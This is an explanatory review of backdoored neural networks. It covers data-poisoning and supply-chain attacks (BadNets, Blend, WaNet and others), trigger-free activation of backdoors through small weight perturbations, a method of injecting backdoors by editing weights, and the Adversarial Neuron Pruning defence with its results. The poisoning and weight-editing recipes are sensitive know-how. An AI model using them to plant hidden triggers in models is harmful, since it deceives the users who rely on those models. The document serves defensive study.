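# Sensitivity of Backdoor Neurons to Adversarial Weight Perturbations

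## Backdoors, neurons and perturbed weights

A neural network learns a task, such as sorting images into classes, by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. An attacker can give the network a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes it return an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on other inputs. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to a backdoored network's weights make it give the attacker's answer even without the trigger, and that networks without a backdoor are much less sensitive to such changes.

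### How poisoned data create a backdoor

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. To plant their simplest backdoor in a network trained on it, Wu and Wang pasted a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard into the bottom right corner of 5 per cent of the training images that did not show planes, and relabelled those images "plane". They then trained the network in the ordinary way. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, summed over clean and poisoned images. To lower this total, the weights have to make the network classify an ordinary cat as a cat and a cat with the checkerboard as a plane. "Plane" is the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to triggered inputs.

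Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly, which was 93.73 per cent here. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it classifies as the attacker wants, which was 99.97 per cent. The ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class, since correctly classifying a plane with a checkerboard on it would otherwise count as a success. An attacker needs both numbers to be high. In *BadNets*, one of the first papers on backdoors, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assume that the user accepts a model only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on the user's own test images. Those images contain no trigger, so the test cannot expose the backdoor.

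The checkerboard attack is all-to-one, meaning that the network assigns every triggered image to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, the target class depends on the image's true class. Usually class 0 becomes class 1, class 1 becomes class 2, and so on, with the last class becoming class 0. Gu and colleagues trained a network to follow this seemingly harder rule on handwritten digits. It misclassified 0.48 per cent of clean digits, against 0.50 per cent for a network without the backdoor, and failed to give the attacker's intended class on only 0.56 per cent of triggered digits.

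Attacks also differ in whether they change the labels. A dirty-label attack relabels the poisoned images, so someone inspecting the training set may notice a cat labelled "plane". A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. Training then pushes the network less strongly to learn the trigger, because the plane in the picture is enough to predict the label. Wu and Wang put the trigger on 80 per cent of the target class in their clean-label experiments.

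### Attackers and their attacks

A data-poisoning attacker can alter some training examples but does not control the training. A supply-chain attacker controls the training or the weights and supplies the finished model. The victim may have outsourced training to a cloud service or downloaded the model from a public repository. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, make nearly the same distinction, between partial and full control. An attacker with full control can rewrite the loss function to suit the backdoor. Some supply-chain attackers skip training and edit the weights directly. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe several such attacks, including one that runs its backdoor through a single neuron in each layer before the output.

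The difference matters for weight sensitivity because a supply-chain attacker can measure how the actual model reacts to perturbation and keep adjusting it before release. A data-poisoning attacker can only test on their own models, without access to the victim's final weights.

Eleven attacks recur in the experiments:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image, like the checkerboard above.
- Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, got a success rate above 97 per cent from 115 poisoned images.
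- The input-aware attack (IAB in some papers, IAD in others) uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained it so that one image's trigger does not work on another.
- WaNet bends the image slightly. Its trigger, which Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced in *WaNet*, is a small, smooth warp that people rarely notice.
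- Bpp reduces the number of colour levels in the image and dithers the result, a trigger that Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) chose in *BppAttack* because human eyes are poor at seeing it.
- SIG is a clean-label attack that lays a faint sinusoidal wave over target-class images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, found that a stronger wave at test time than in training makes it work better.
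- The label-consistent attack (CLB or LC) is also clean-label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first make the poisoned images hard to classify, so that the network has to lean on the trigger.
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, requires examples of the target class only, and alters 0.05 per cent of the training data or less.
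- AdvDoor takes as its trigger a single faint perturbation, optimised in advance to push many different images towards the target class.
- Adap-Blend cuts a blended trigger into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each poisoned image. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, designed it to keep triggered and clean images close together in the network's internal features.
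- SSDT has triggers that vary from image to image and work only on images from chosen source classes. According to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, this too brings the internal features of triggered images close to those of clean ones.

The input-aware attack, WaNet, Bpp and SSDT require control of the training, so Xu and Koffas group them with the supply-chain attacks. The other seven need only altered training data. Most of the design effort behind these attacks went into hiding the trigger from people who look at the images, or from defences that compare internal features. But however well the attacker hides the trigger, the weights must still encode the backdoor behaviour, so a parameter-space defence examines the weights instead of searching inputs for triggers.

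### Neurons and dormancy

A network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Its output, or activation, is h = σ(w·x + b), where x holds the outputs of the previous layer, w holds the weights, b is the bias, and σ is the nonlinear function. The usual σ is ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero.

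Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces a map of activations, called a channel. Every position in a channel shares the same filter, so work on backdoors generally treats a channel as one neuron. This makes the problem much smaller, since Wu and Wang count about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, a common test network.

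In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is exactly zero. In practice, a neuron is called "dormant on clean inputs" even if its average activation over clean images is only close to zero. Gu and colleagues had found such neurons in a network that recognized American traffic signs, where the trigger was a sticker. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer activated only when the sticker was present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition.

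A backdoor neuron is better understood as one that contributes strongly to the backdoor behaviour than as one that stays dormant until the trigger appears. Requiring dormancy would be too narrow because Liu and colleagues also built an attack that concentrates the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, which are therefore active even without the trigger.

In an early experiment, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of these three groups of neurons by a factor k, then retrained the network's final layers to read Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. They wanted the backdoor to survive the retraining, which they measured by low accuracy on signs with the sticker. With the weights unchanged, accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on stickered ones. It fell to 68.3 and 45.1 per cent at k = 20, and to 59.4 and 30.8 per cent at k = 100. Larger weights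 strengthened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on clean signs. The neurons may not have been completely inactive on clean inputs, though the retraining makes it hard to be sure.

Many networks apply batch normalisation between a neuron's weighted sum and its nonlinear function. This brings each channel to a standard mean and spread over a batch of inputs, then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 1.1 has no effect in these networks, because the normalisation divides the 1.1 back out. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale and shift there instead.

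### Perturbing inputs and perturbing weights

Most research on fooling neural networks studies changes to the input. An adversarial example is an image with a small, often invisible alteration, optimised to make the network err. The alteration is specific to that image. Changing the weights instead may shift the network's outputs for all images at once, without altering the images.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation, the search for the small weight change that does the most harm, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. The paper is about adversarial training, not backdoors. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples in order to resist them, but that resistance tends to weaken on new images. One of their networks correctly classified 84 per cent of adversarial examples made from its training images, but only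 43 per cent of those made from test images. They noticed that the gap was wider when the loss rose more steeply around the trained weights, a property known as sharpness, so they trained networks to reduce sharpness directly.

Ordinary adversarial training minimises ρ(w), the loss on adversarial examples at weights w. Wu, Xia and Wang minimise the largest value of ρ(w + v) over small changes v. At each step they craft adversarial images, move the weights in the direction that most raises the loss over the whole batch, compute the training update at these perturbed weights, and apply it to the original weights. They limit v in each layer to a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. An absolute limit would mean little, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged.

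The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. In their comparison, random perturbations raised the loss noticeably only at γ = 1, when they were as large as the weights themselves. The chosen perturbation did far more damage at γ = 0.005.

The method improved robustness in training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting, which is the loss of robustness that occurs when adversarial training runs too long. It also finds that large weight perturbations reduce robustness. The 2020 figures fit this account, because the gain was larger at the end of training than at the best point. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, the method raised robust accuracy from 27.22 to 30.71 per cent at the best point and from 20.82 to 30.28 per cent at the end.

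Wu and Wang adapted the idea to backdoors the next year. In an adversarial neuron perturbation, one multiplier scales all of a neuron's weights and another scales its bias. Both multipliers must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows changes of up to 10 per cent. Within those limits, the method searches for the multipliers that maximise the loss on clean images. The search uses no trigger or information about the target class.

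### Activating a backdoor and inserting one

Small weight changes can also insert a backdoor into a clean network. This method is called adversarial weight perturbation, the same name as the 2020 training method, and is easy to confuse with the adversarial neuron perturbation that Wu and Wang use to activate a backdoor. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, considered an attacker who downloads a public model, alters it slightly and puts it back online, where users might mistake the differences for rounding errors. They started from a clean trained network and optimised it to give the target label on triggered inputs while keeping its original answers on ordinary inputs. After each step, they pulled every weight back to within a fixed distance of its original value.

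On CIFAR-10, the trigger was a blank square of 5 by 5 pixels and the target class was "dog". With each weight allowed to change by at most 0.005, a 56-layer network assigned 99.92 per cent of triggered images to "dog", while its clean accuracy fell from 93.27 to 91.95 per cent. The triggered images included real dogs, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. The Euclidean norm of the overall change was 5.65 per cent of the norm of the weights. The attack was less effective on a 20-layer network, which at the same limit assigned 90.62 per cent of triggered images to "dog" and lost about four points of clean accuracy. The method also worked on text classifiers, with a single added word as the trigger. In all these cases the attacker needed the original training data.

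After Garg and colleagues perturb a network, it still needs its trigger and behaves on other inputs much as it did before. Wu and Wang perturb a network that already has a backdoor until ordinary images activate the backdoor. The perturbation budgets are also not comparable, because Garg and colleagues limit the absolute change to each weight, while Wu and Wang scale all of a neuron's weights together.

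The insertion result makes the 2021 finding less surprising, since it shows that small weight changes can teach a clean network to give an attacker's chosen answer, such as "dog", when the trigger is present. But Garg and colleagues wrote the trigger and the target class into their objective, and Wu and Wang's search includes neither. The insertion result therefore doesn't explain why a search designed only to make the network wrong so often arrives at the attacker's class.

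## Perturbation experiments: activating a backdoor without its trigger

Wu and Wang searched for weight perturbations that made a network misclassify CIFAR-10 images, with any of the nine wrong labels counting as a success. In the backdoored networks they tested, most of the misclassified images still received the label the attacker had chosen.

### The 2021 experiment

With 1 + δ as the multiplier for a neuron's weights and 1 + ξ as the multiplier for its bias, the perturbed neuron's output is

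h = σ((1 + δ)w·x + (1 + ξ)b).

Every neuron has its own δ and ξ, each between −ε and ε. Within this budget, Wu and Wang maximise

L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

the average loss on a set of clean images with correct labels. In this formula w and b stand for all the weights and biases in the network, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor.

The experiment used ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation, so the factors apply to the learned scale γ and shift β. The output becomes h = σ((1 + δ)γz + (1 + ξ)β), where z is the normalised sum. The search sets about 9,600 numbers, two for each channel.

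No formula gives the best values directly, so Wu and Wang approximate them by projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial examples, which they use here to raise the loss. The method starts from random values within the budget. At each step it calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each δ and ξ, moves them all slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any that have crossed the limit back to it. Wu and Wang took 300 steps of 0.001.

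These steps add up to 0.3, the largest budget in their control experiment. At that budget, a δ that started at −0.3 could rise no higher than zero. Gradient searches can also stop at a local optimum. The measured damage is therefore a lower bound on the maximum damage possible within the budget.

The experiment compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. In both attacks, the target class for all triggered images was "plane". As the perturbation budget grew, all three networks misclassified more clean images, but the backdoored networks had the higher error rate at every budget. Most of the images they misclassified were classified as "plane". The clean network also drifted towards one class, "cat", but it assigned a much smaller share of images to "plane". A drift towards a single class therefore does not prove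 that a network has a backdoor.

*BAN* later repeated the comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found the same difference between backdoored and clean networks. But the results varied widely between searches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the random starting point.

### The control for class imbalance

BadNets changes the class sizes as well as adding a trigger. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. Relabelling 5 per cent of the images in the other nine classes leaves 7,250 images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in every other class. A network trained on this imbalanced data might default to "plane" whenever its weights are perturbed, even without a backdoor.

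To test this, Wu and Wang replaced the mislabelled images with extra images of real planes from another labelled dataset and trained a clean network on the result. Under perturbation, its error rate was almost the same as the original clean network's. The BadNets network assigned far more images to "plane" than the new network did, although both training sets had the same class sizes.

They also perturbed a network with a SIG backdoor. SIG is a clean-label attack, so the classes stay equal in size. This network still made more errors than the clean ones at the same perturbation budget, and most of those errors were predictions of the target class.

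The SIG result also helps rule out another possible explanation for the sensitivity. In the BadNets training set, the images labelled "plane" include cats, ships and trucks, which might make the network classify a wider range of images as planes. Under SIG, every image labelled "plane" shows a plane. Together, the two controls make it likely that the backdoor itself causes the sensitivity.

The evidence is narrow, though. The experiment and its controls cover five networks of one design, trained on one set of images, and the target class is always "plane". A backdoor targeting "cat" would have been a harder test, because perturbing the clean network already shifts its predictions toward "cat". Wu and Wang also plot the results as curves, with error bars over five runs, but give no exact values, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is or to compare it with later measurements.

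The search perturbs every neuron at once, so the experiment shows that the network as a whole is sensitive but not which neurons are responsible. Wu and Wang nonetheless conclude that the sensitive neurons are strongly related to the backdoor. Their pruning method, which builds on this finding, tests that conclusion more directly.

### Can rescaling activate a dormant neuron?

Wu and Wang's explanation for the effect is that suitable values of δ and ξ raise a dormant backdoor neuron's output until the neuron behaves as if the trigger were present.

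A single invented neuron illustrates how this could work. Suppose that on some clean image its weighted inputs add up to 2.0 and its bias is −2.2. The total is −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. With a budget of 0.1, the perturbation can multiply the weights by 1.1 and the bias by 0.9, and the total becomes

1.1 × 2.0 − 0.9 × 2.2 = 0.22.

The neuron is now active, although the image has not changed. Changing the weights alone would not have been enough, since 1.1 × 2.0 equals 2.2 but does not exceed it.

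The smallest budget that activates the neuron is the one at which the two parts cancel:

(1 + ε) × 2.0 = (1 − ε) × 2.2, so ε = 0.2 / 4.2 ≈ 0.048.

More generally, if the input sum is s and the bias is −B, where B > s > 0, the threshold is (B − s) / (B + s). With a bias of −3.0 instead of −2.2, the threshold would be 0.2. Small perturbations can therefore activate only neurons that were already close to activation.

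The example works because the input sum and the bias have opposite signs. In their main text, Wu and Wang describe a case where both are positive. The neuron is then already active, and the perturbation can multiply its output by at most 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, an output of 0.05 rises to 0.055, which is unlikely to matter on its own.

If both terms are negative, rescaling the neuron cannot activate it. Wu and Wang correctly note that shrinking a negative term raises the total, but multiplying both terms by positive factors leaves them negative, so ReLU still returns zero.

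In that case the change has to come from earlier layers. For example, a neuron might receive an output of 1.0 from each of two earlier neurons, with weights of 2.0 and −2.1 and a bias of −0.05. The weighted inputs sum to −0.1, and adding the bias gives −0.15, so the neuron is inactive. Multiplying an earlier ReLU neuron's weights and bias by 1.1 multiplies its output by 1.1, so with a budget of 0.1, one of these outputs can rise to 1.1 and the other can fall to 0.9. The total becomes 2.2 − 1.89 − 0.05 = 0.26, and the neuron is active. In a deep network, such small shifts can build up over many layers.

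Batch normalisation may make this case common among neurons that respond only to the trigger. As a simplified example, suppose a channel's sum takes one value on the 5 per cent of training images with a trigger and another on the rest. Normalising these values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one gives about 4.4 on triggered images and −0.23 on clean ones. If the channel's learned scale is positive, rescaling the channel itself can activate it on a clean image only if its learned shift is also positive.

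The search can also get stuck. When a ReLU neuron's total is below zero, a slight change in δ or ξ leaves its output at zero, so the gradient for both is zero. A random start can get around this. For the neuron with an input sum of 2.0 and a bias of −2.2, about one random start in seven at a budget of 0.1 activates it immediately, and the gradient can then increase its output. A real channel is more likely to start active, because it needs to be active at only some positions in some images. Still, this dependence on the random start could partly explain why results in *BAN* varied between searches.

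Wu and Wang did not report the activations of individual neurons before and after perturbation. Their explanation is plausible for neurons near the threshold, and for other neurons if it includes changes in earlier layers, but the experiment does not test it.

### Why the errors go to the target class

Dormancy only partly explains why a search for any kind of error should favour backdoor neurons. According to *BAN*, training has also created a shortcut by connecting these neurons directly to the target class. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, add that once active, these neurons outweigh the others, so a single weight change has much the same effect on many different inputs.

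The search maximises the average loss over all the images. A change that makes cats look like dogs raises the loss on cats but may lower it on dogs, whereas pushing every image towards "plane" raises the loss on nine classes out of ten. The same reasoning explains why the clean network drifted towards a single class. An all-to-one backdoor makes the push towards "plane" much easier, because the network has already been trained to output "plane" when the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. An all-to-all attack sends triggered images to different classes, so this argument gives no reason to expect its errors to concentrate in one class.

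Poisoned networks may be biased towards the target class before anyone perturbs their weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which poisoned networks' ordinary mistakes tended towards that class. The BadNets network misclassified only about 6 per cent of clean test images before perturbation, so these mistakes cannot account for many of the later errors. But the perturbation could be strengthening an existing bias, and the same shortcut might cause both the bias and the later errors.

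The bias toward the target class may not be limited to weight perturbations. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), an earlier study found that adversarial changes to clean images also disproportionately caused backdoored networks to predict the target class.

### Mathematical results

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives a more general counterpart of the single-neuron threshold, the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen change in the network's output. If the layer receives the input vector x and its weighted sums must change by a vector d to produce the new output, the smallest weight change has Euclidean norm ‖d‖ / ‖x‖. This norm is small when the sums are already close to values that would give another answer, or when the inputs are large. The exact result requires the later layers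 to be locally invertible, so that the desired output determines d.

They also give a looser bound that covers changes to several layers at once. To change the network's answer on an image, a perturbation must have a Euclidean norm of at least

m / (√2 × K),

where m is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score, and K limits how fast the scores can change as the weights move. Evans and Tanner apply their results to a different kind of backdoor, one that stays inactive until the user compresses the model. The bound holds for clean networks too, and so it cannot tell us why backdoored ones should be more sensitive.

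Zeng and colleagues address that question for text classifiers. Their backdoors are triggered by features such as writing style or sentence structure, so there is no fixed word to search for. They perturb three weight matrices in one attention layer, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another. As in the 2021 experiment, they change the weights relative to their original values, but each weight has its own factor.

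Their search is also targeted. It picks a class, finds a perturbation that sends a few texts to that class, and checks whether the same perturbation works on other texts. When the class was the attacker's target, the perturbation carried over to new texts more readily in backdoored models than in clean ones. This supports the claim that small weight changes can activate a backdoor without its trigger, but it gives no evidence on whether an untargeted search would find the target class.

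They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model with two classes. Each input is a sequence of vectors, centred on μ for the target class and on −μ for the other. The trigger shifts one vector in the sequence by a small amount t, at right angles to μ. The network applies a single filter w, followed by a ReLU, to every vector and classifies the input from a weighted average of the results.

The theorem allows w to change by a fraction ε of its length, where ε = √2 ‖t‖ / ‖μ‖ and ε < 1/4. If both networks are accurate and μ is large enough, then with high probability no such change makes the clean network assign inputs from the other class to the target, but at least one makes the backdoored network do so.

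The difference arises because the filter must respond strongly to t, which is small, and this requires a large w. A fixed percentage change in w is therefore a large absolute change. When that change points along −μ, the filter responds to ordinary inputs from the other class, and the network assigns them to the target class.

This argument depends on changing the filter's direction. In this model, the filter's sum on ordinary inputs from the other class is about −2, and the filter has no bias. Rescaling the whole filter, as Wu and Wang do, would therefore leave the sum negative and the filter inactive. The theorem supports a link between backdoors and weight sensitivity, but not the claim that rescaling a dormant neuron is enough to activate it.

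### Random and adversarial weight noise

In the 2020 work on adversarial training, random weight changes did far less harm than chosen ones of the same size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this difference in networks without backdoors. In their gradient-based test, they calculated the gradient once and moved every parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. In the random test, they chose the directions at random. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, which was 94.3 per cent before any change.

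| Change to each parameter | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, gradient-based (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 94.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.001 | about 94.3 | 36.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy. At a change of 0.001, the random noise had almost no effect on accuracy, while the gradient-based change cut it by more than half. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the same gradient-based change reduced accuracy from 72.5 to 22.2 per cent.

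Sun and colleagues explain this by the number of parameters. For a small perturbation of length r, the largest possible rise in the loss is about r times the length of the gradient. A random direction in k dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient, and as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. By their formula, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about √(2 / πk) times the maximum. That is roughly one part in 4,000 for the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. For the roughly 9,600 factors in the 2021 experiment, it is about one part in 120, so random noise has more effect there but is still far from the worst case. Sun and colleagues infer that the loss around a trained network is fairly flat except in a few steep directions. This is relevant to sharpness, but the result comes from clean networks and is not evidence about backdoors in particular.

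*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) added Gaussian noise to the weights of 1,000 copies of a backdoored network, on a scale set by the difference between two trained networks. The noisy copies had low accuracy on clean images, but the attack success rate on triggered images remained high. A network that assigned every image to the target class would produce the same pattern, so these results cannot show whether the noise also activated the backdoor on clean images.

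Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, tested more directly whether unoptimised noise reveals the target class. They added Gaussian noise to the input, all the weights, or the internal activations. With enough noise in the activations, the network's prediction no longer depended on the image. Clean networks then spread their predictions over several classes, while backdoored ones predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. They saw this in three network designs and with five attacks, including BadNets and the input-aware attack.

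Ren and colleagues report that simple noise in the inputs or weights typically does not activate the backdoor. The comparison with weight noise is imperfect because that method became unstable at high noise levels. Zeng and colleagues found a possible exception. When they moved the weights of a backdoored text classifier along two random directions, its confidence in the target class peaked in three places, while a clean model showed no comparable peaks. Random weight changes may therefore sometimes push a model toward the target class, though Ren and colleagues' results suggest this is unusual in image classifiers.

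The different effects of weight noise and activation noise fit part of the dormant-neuron account. Noise added after the ReLU can give an inactive neuron a positive output whatever the signs of its input sum and bias, so there is no need to search for the right combination of factors. Backdoored networks then choose the target class, which suggests that internal activity can produce the attacker's answer without a trigger. But the noise in these tests was strong enough to overwhelm the signal from the image, whereas the 2021 experiment included small perturbation budgets. The effect was also weaker in a vision Transformer. As Ren and colleagues increased the noise, its answers first concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again.

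## Pruning experiments: removing the neurons that react most

The perturbation experiments could not show which neurons carry the backdoor. Pruning tests this more directly by removing neurons, which means setting their weights to zero. If the neurons that react most to perturbation carry the backdoor, removing them should stop the trigger from working and preserve most of the clean accuracy. Wu and Wang turned this test into a defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which needs a few clean images but no knowledge of the trigger.

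### How Adversarial Neuron Pruning works

ANP multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask m. A mask of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a mask of 0 removes its weights. ANP always keeps the bias, because removing it could further reduce clean accuracy.

A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons, so there are 2 to the power of 4,810 ways to choose which ones to keep. ANP avoids this problem by letting each mask take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. It looks for the masks that minimise

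α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b),

where the maximum covers all δ and ξ between −ε and ε. L(m ⊙ w, b) is the masked network's ordinary loss on clean images, and keeping it low preserves accuracy. The maximum is the loss of the same network under adversarial neuron perturbation. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2, so the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the ordinary loss, and a perturbation budget of 0.4.

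This formula adds the perturbation to the mask, so it can scale a neuron's weights by anything from 0.6 to 1.4 when the mask is 1, and from −0.4 to 0.4 when the mask is 0. Lowering a mask therefore limits how far the perturbation can amplify the neuron. If a neuron does harm when amplified and contributes little to classifying clean images, a low mask reduces the perturbed loss while barely raising the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss gets worse when the mask is low on a neuron that helps to tell cats from dogs.

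All masks start at 1. The search then repeats four steps 2,000 times:

1. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw a random δ and ξ within the budget for every neuron.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, and move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has crossed the limit back to it.
4. Adjust the masks to lower the combined objective, keeping them between 0 and 1.

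At the end, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and restores the others to full strength.

The earlier experiment used 300 small steps to find a perturbation, whereas ANP takes one large step each time to save computation. This step puts each factor with a nonzero gradient on the side that raises the loss. Half of these factors reach the limit and the rest land between zero and the limit, so the average change is three quarters of the limit.

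ANP removes neurons without retraining the weights, so any fall in the ASR must come from the missing neurons. This makes its results easier to interpret than those of fine-tuning, which trains the network further on clean images. Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor, but it changes weights throughout the network and so gives little evidence of where the backdoor was.

### Results with 500 and 50 clean images

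Wu and Wang tested ANP on six backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They gave it 500 clean images, 1 per cent of the training set, and then repeated the test with 50. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy before | With 500 images | With 50 images | ASR before | With 500 images | With 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73 | 90.20 | 86.62 | 99.97 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
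| Blend | 94.82 | 93.44 | 88.12 | 100.0 | 0.46 | 5.70 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 93.89 | 92.62 | 88.54 | 98.49 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.10 | 92.79 | 85.66 | 92.88 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| Label-consistent | 93.78 | 92.67 | 86.73 | 99.94 | 3.98 | 0.23 |
| SIG | 93.64 | 93.40 | 89.54 | 94.26 | 0.28 | 2.85 |

With 500 images, the ASR fell below 1 per cent for five of the six backdoors and to 3.98 per cent for the label-consistent attack, while clean accuracy dropped by 1.47 points on average. With 50 images, the ASR stayed below 6 per cent, but clean accuracy dropped by about 6.5 points on average. Fifty images were therefore enough to find the backdoor neurons, but with so few, ANP also removed more neurons that the network needed.

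With 50 images, the ASR for Blend had a standard deviation of 8.87 points, larger than its mean, so some runs must have left much more of the backdoor in place than others. For BadNets, the mean and standard deviation with 50 images are identical to those with 500, which may be a copying error.

ANP removed the input-aware all-to-all backdoor, even though an all-to-all backdoor has no single class towards which a perturbation can push every image. This suggests that backdoor neurons can be sensitive without a single target class, although later tests on other all-to-all backdoors had mixed results.

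ANP also did better than fine-pruning, a 2018 defence that removes the neurons least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. With the same 500 images, fine-pruning left the ASR at 65.39 per cent for Blend and 32.36 per cent for the all-to-all input-aware attack. This is some evidence that sensitivity identifies backdoor neurons better than dormancy does. But fine-pruning removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer, while ANP could remove them from any layer, which may also explain the difference.

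The clearest evidence linking a few sensitive neurons to a backdoor comes from a much smaller network, which Wu and Wang trained to read handwritten digits. Removing two of its 48 convolutional neurons cut the ASR from 99.99 to 0.43 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 99.34 to 99.04 per cent. Limiting ANP to the fully connected layer gave worse results even though it removed 150 of 512 neurons, with an ASR of 4.42 per cent and clean accuracy of 92.48 per cent. Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most involved in a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers.

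### What the perturbation adds

For a BadNets network, Wu and Wang tested whether the perturbation matters by setting α to 1, which leaves only the ordinary loss. No mask came close to zero, and the ASR stayed high throughout the search. With the perturbation included, a group of masks fell to zero and the ASR dropped.

A second comparison suggests that the perturbation matters less than this result implies. Wu and Wang removed neurons in order of their mask values, lowest first, instead of using a threshold. With or without the perturbation, the ASR became low once they had removed a little over 5 per cent of the neurons. The ordinary loss alone therefore ranked the backdoor neurons near the bottom, presumably because they do little for clean images.

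Without the perturbation, removing more than 5 per cent of the neurons also caused a marked drop in clean accuracy, because some useful neurons had masks about as low as those of the backdoor neurons. The perturbation prevented this drop. Its main contribution was to separate backdoor neurons from useful ones.

The result holds across a range of settings. On the BadNets network, ANP kept the ASR below 4 per cent and clean accuracy at 90 per cent or more for values of α between 0.1 and 0.6. It also worked reasonably well for budgets between 0.2 and 0.7, although the ASR was still 7.45 per cent at 0.2. Larger budgets reduced clean accuracy.

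### Why a stronger search can do worse

If sensitivity marks backdoor neurons, a more thorough search for the worst perturbation might find them more reliably. Wu and Wang tested this on a network backdoored with Blend by varying the number of steps used to find each perturbation. The network's accuracy was 94.82 per cent before pruning.

| Budget | Steps | Neurons removed | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
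|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19 | 93.62 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40 | 93.07 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06 | 92.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90 | 92.72 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

More steps helped at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.4 they made the defence worse, even though ANP removed more neurons. Wu and Wang argue that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, so a thorough search finds too many to tell which belong to the backdoor. This fits their earlier finding that clean networks also fail under large enough perturbations.

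But flagging extra neurons cannot fully explain the result. ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below a fixed threshold, so flagging one neuron does not save another from removal. Since the ASR reached 31.34 per cent, some backdoor neurons that the one-step version removed almost certainly kept high masks in the ten-step version. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original, so most of the neurons removed instead probably contributed little to it.

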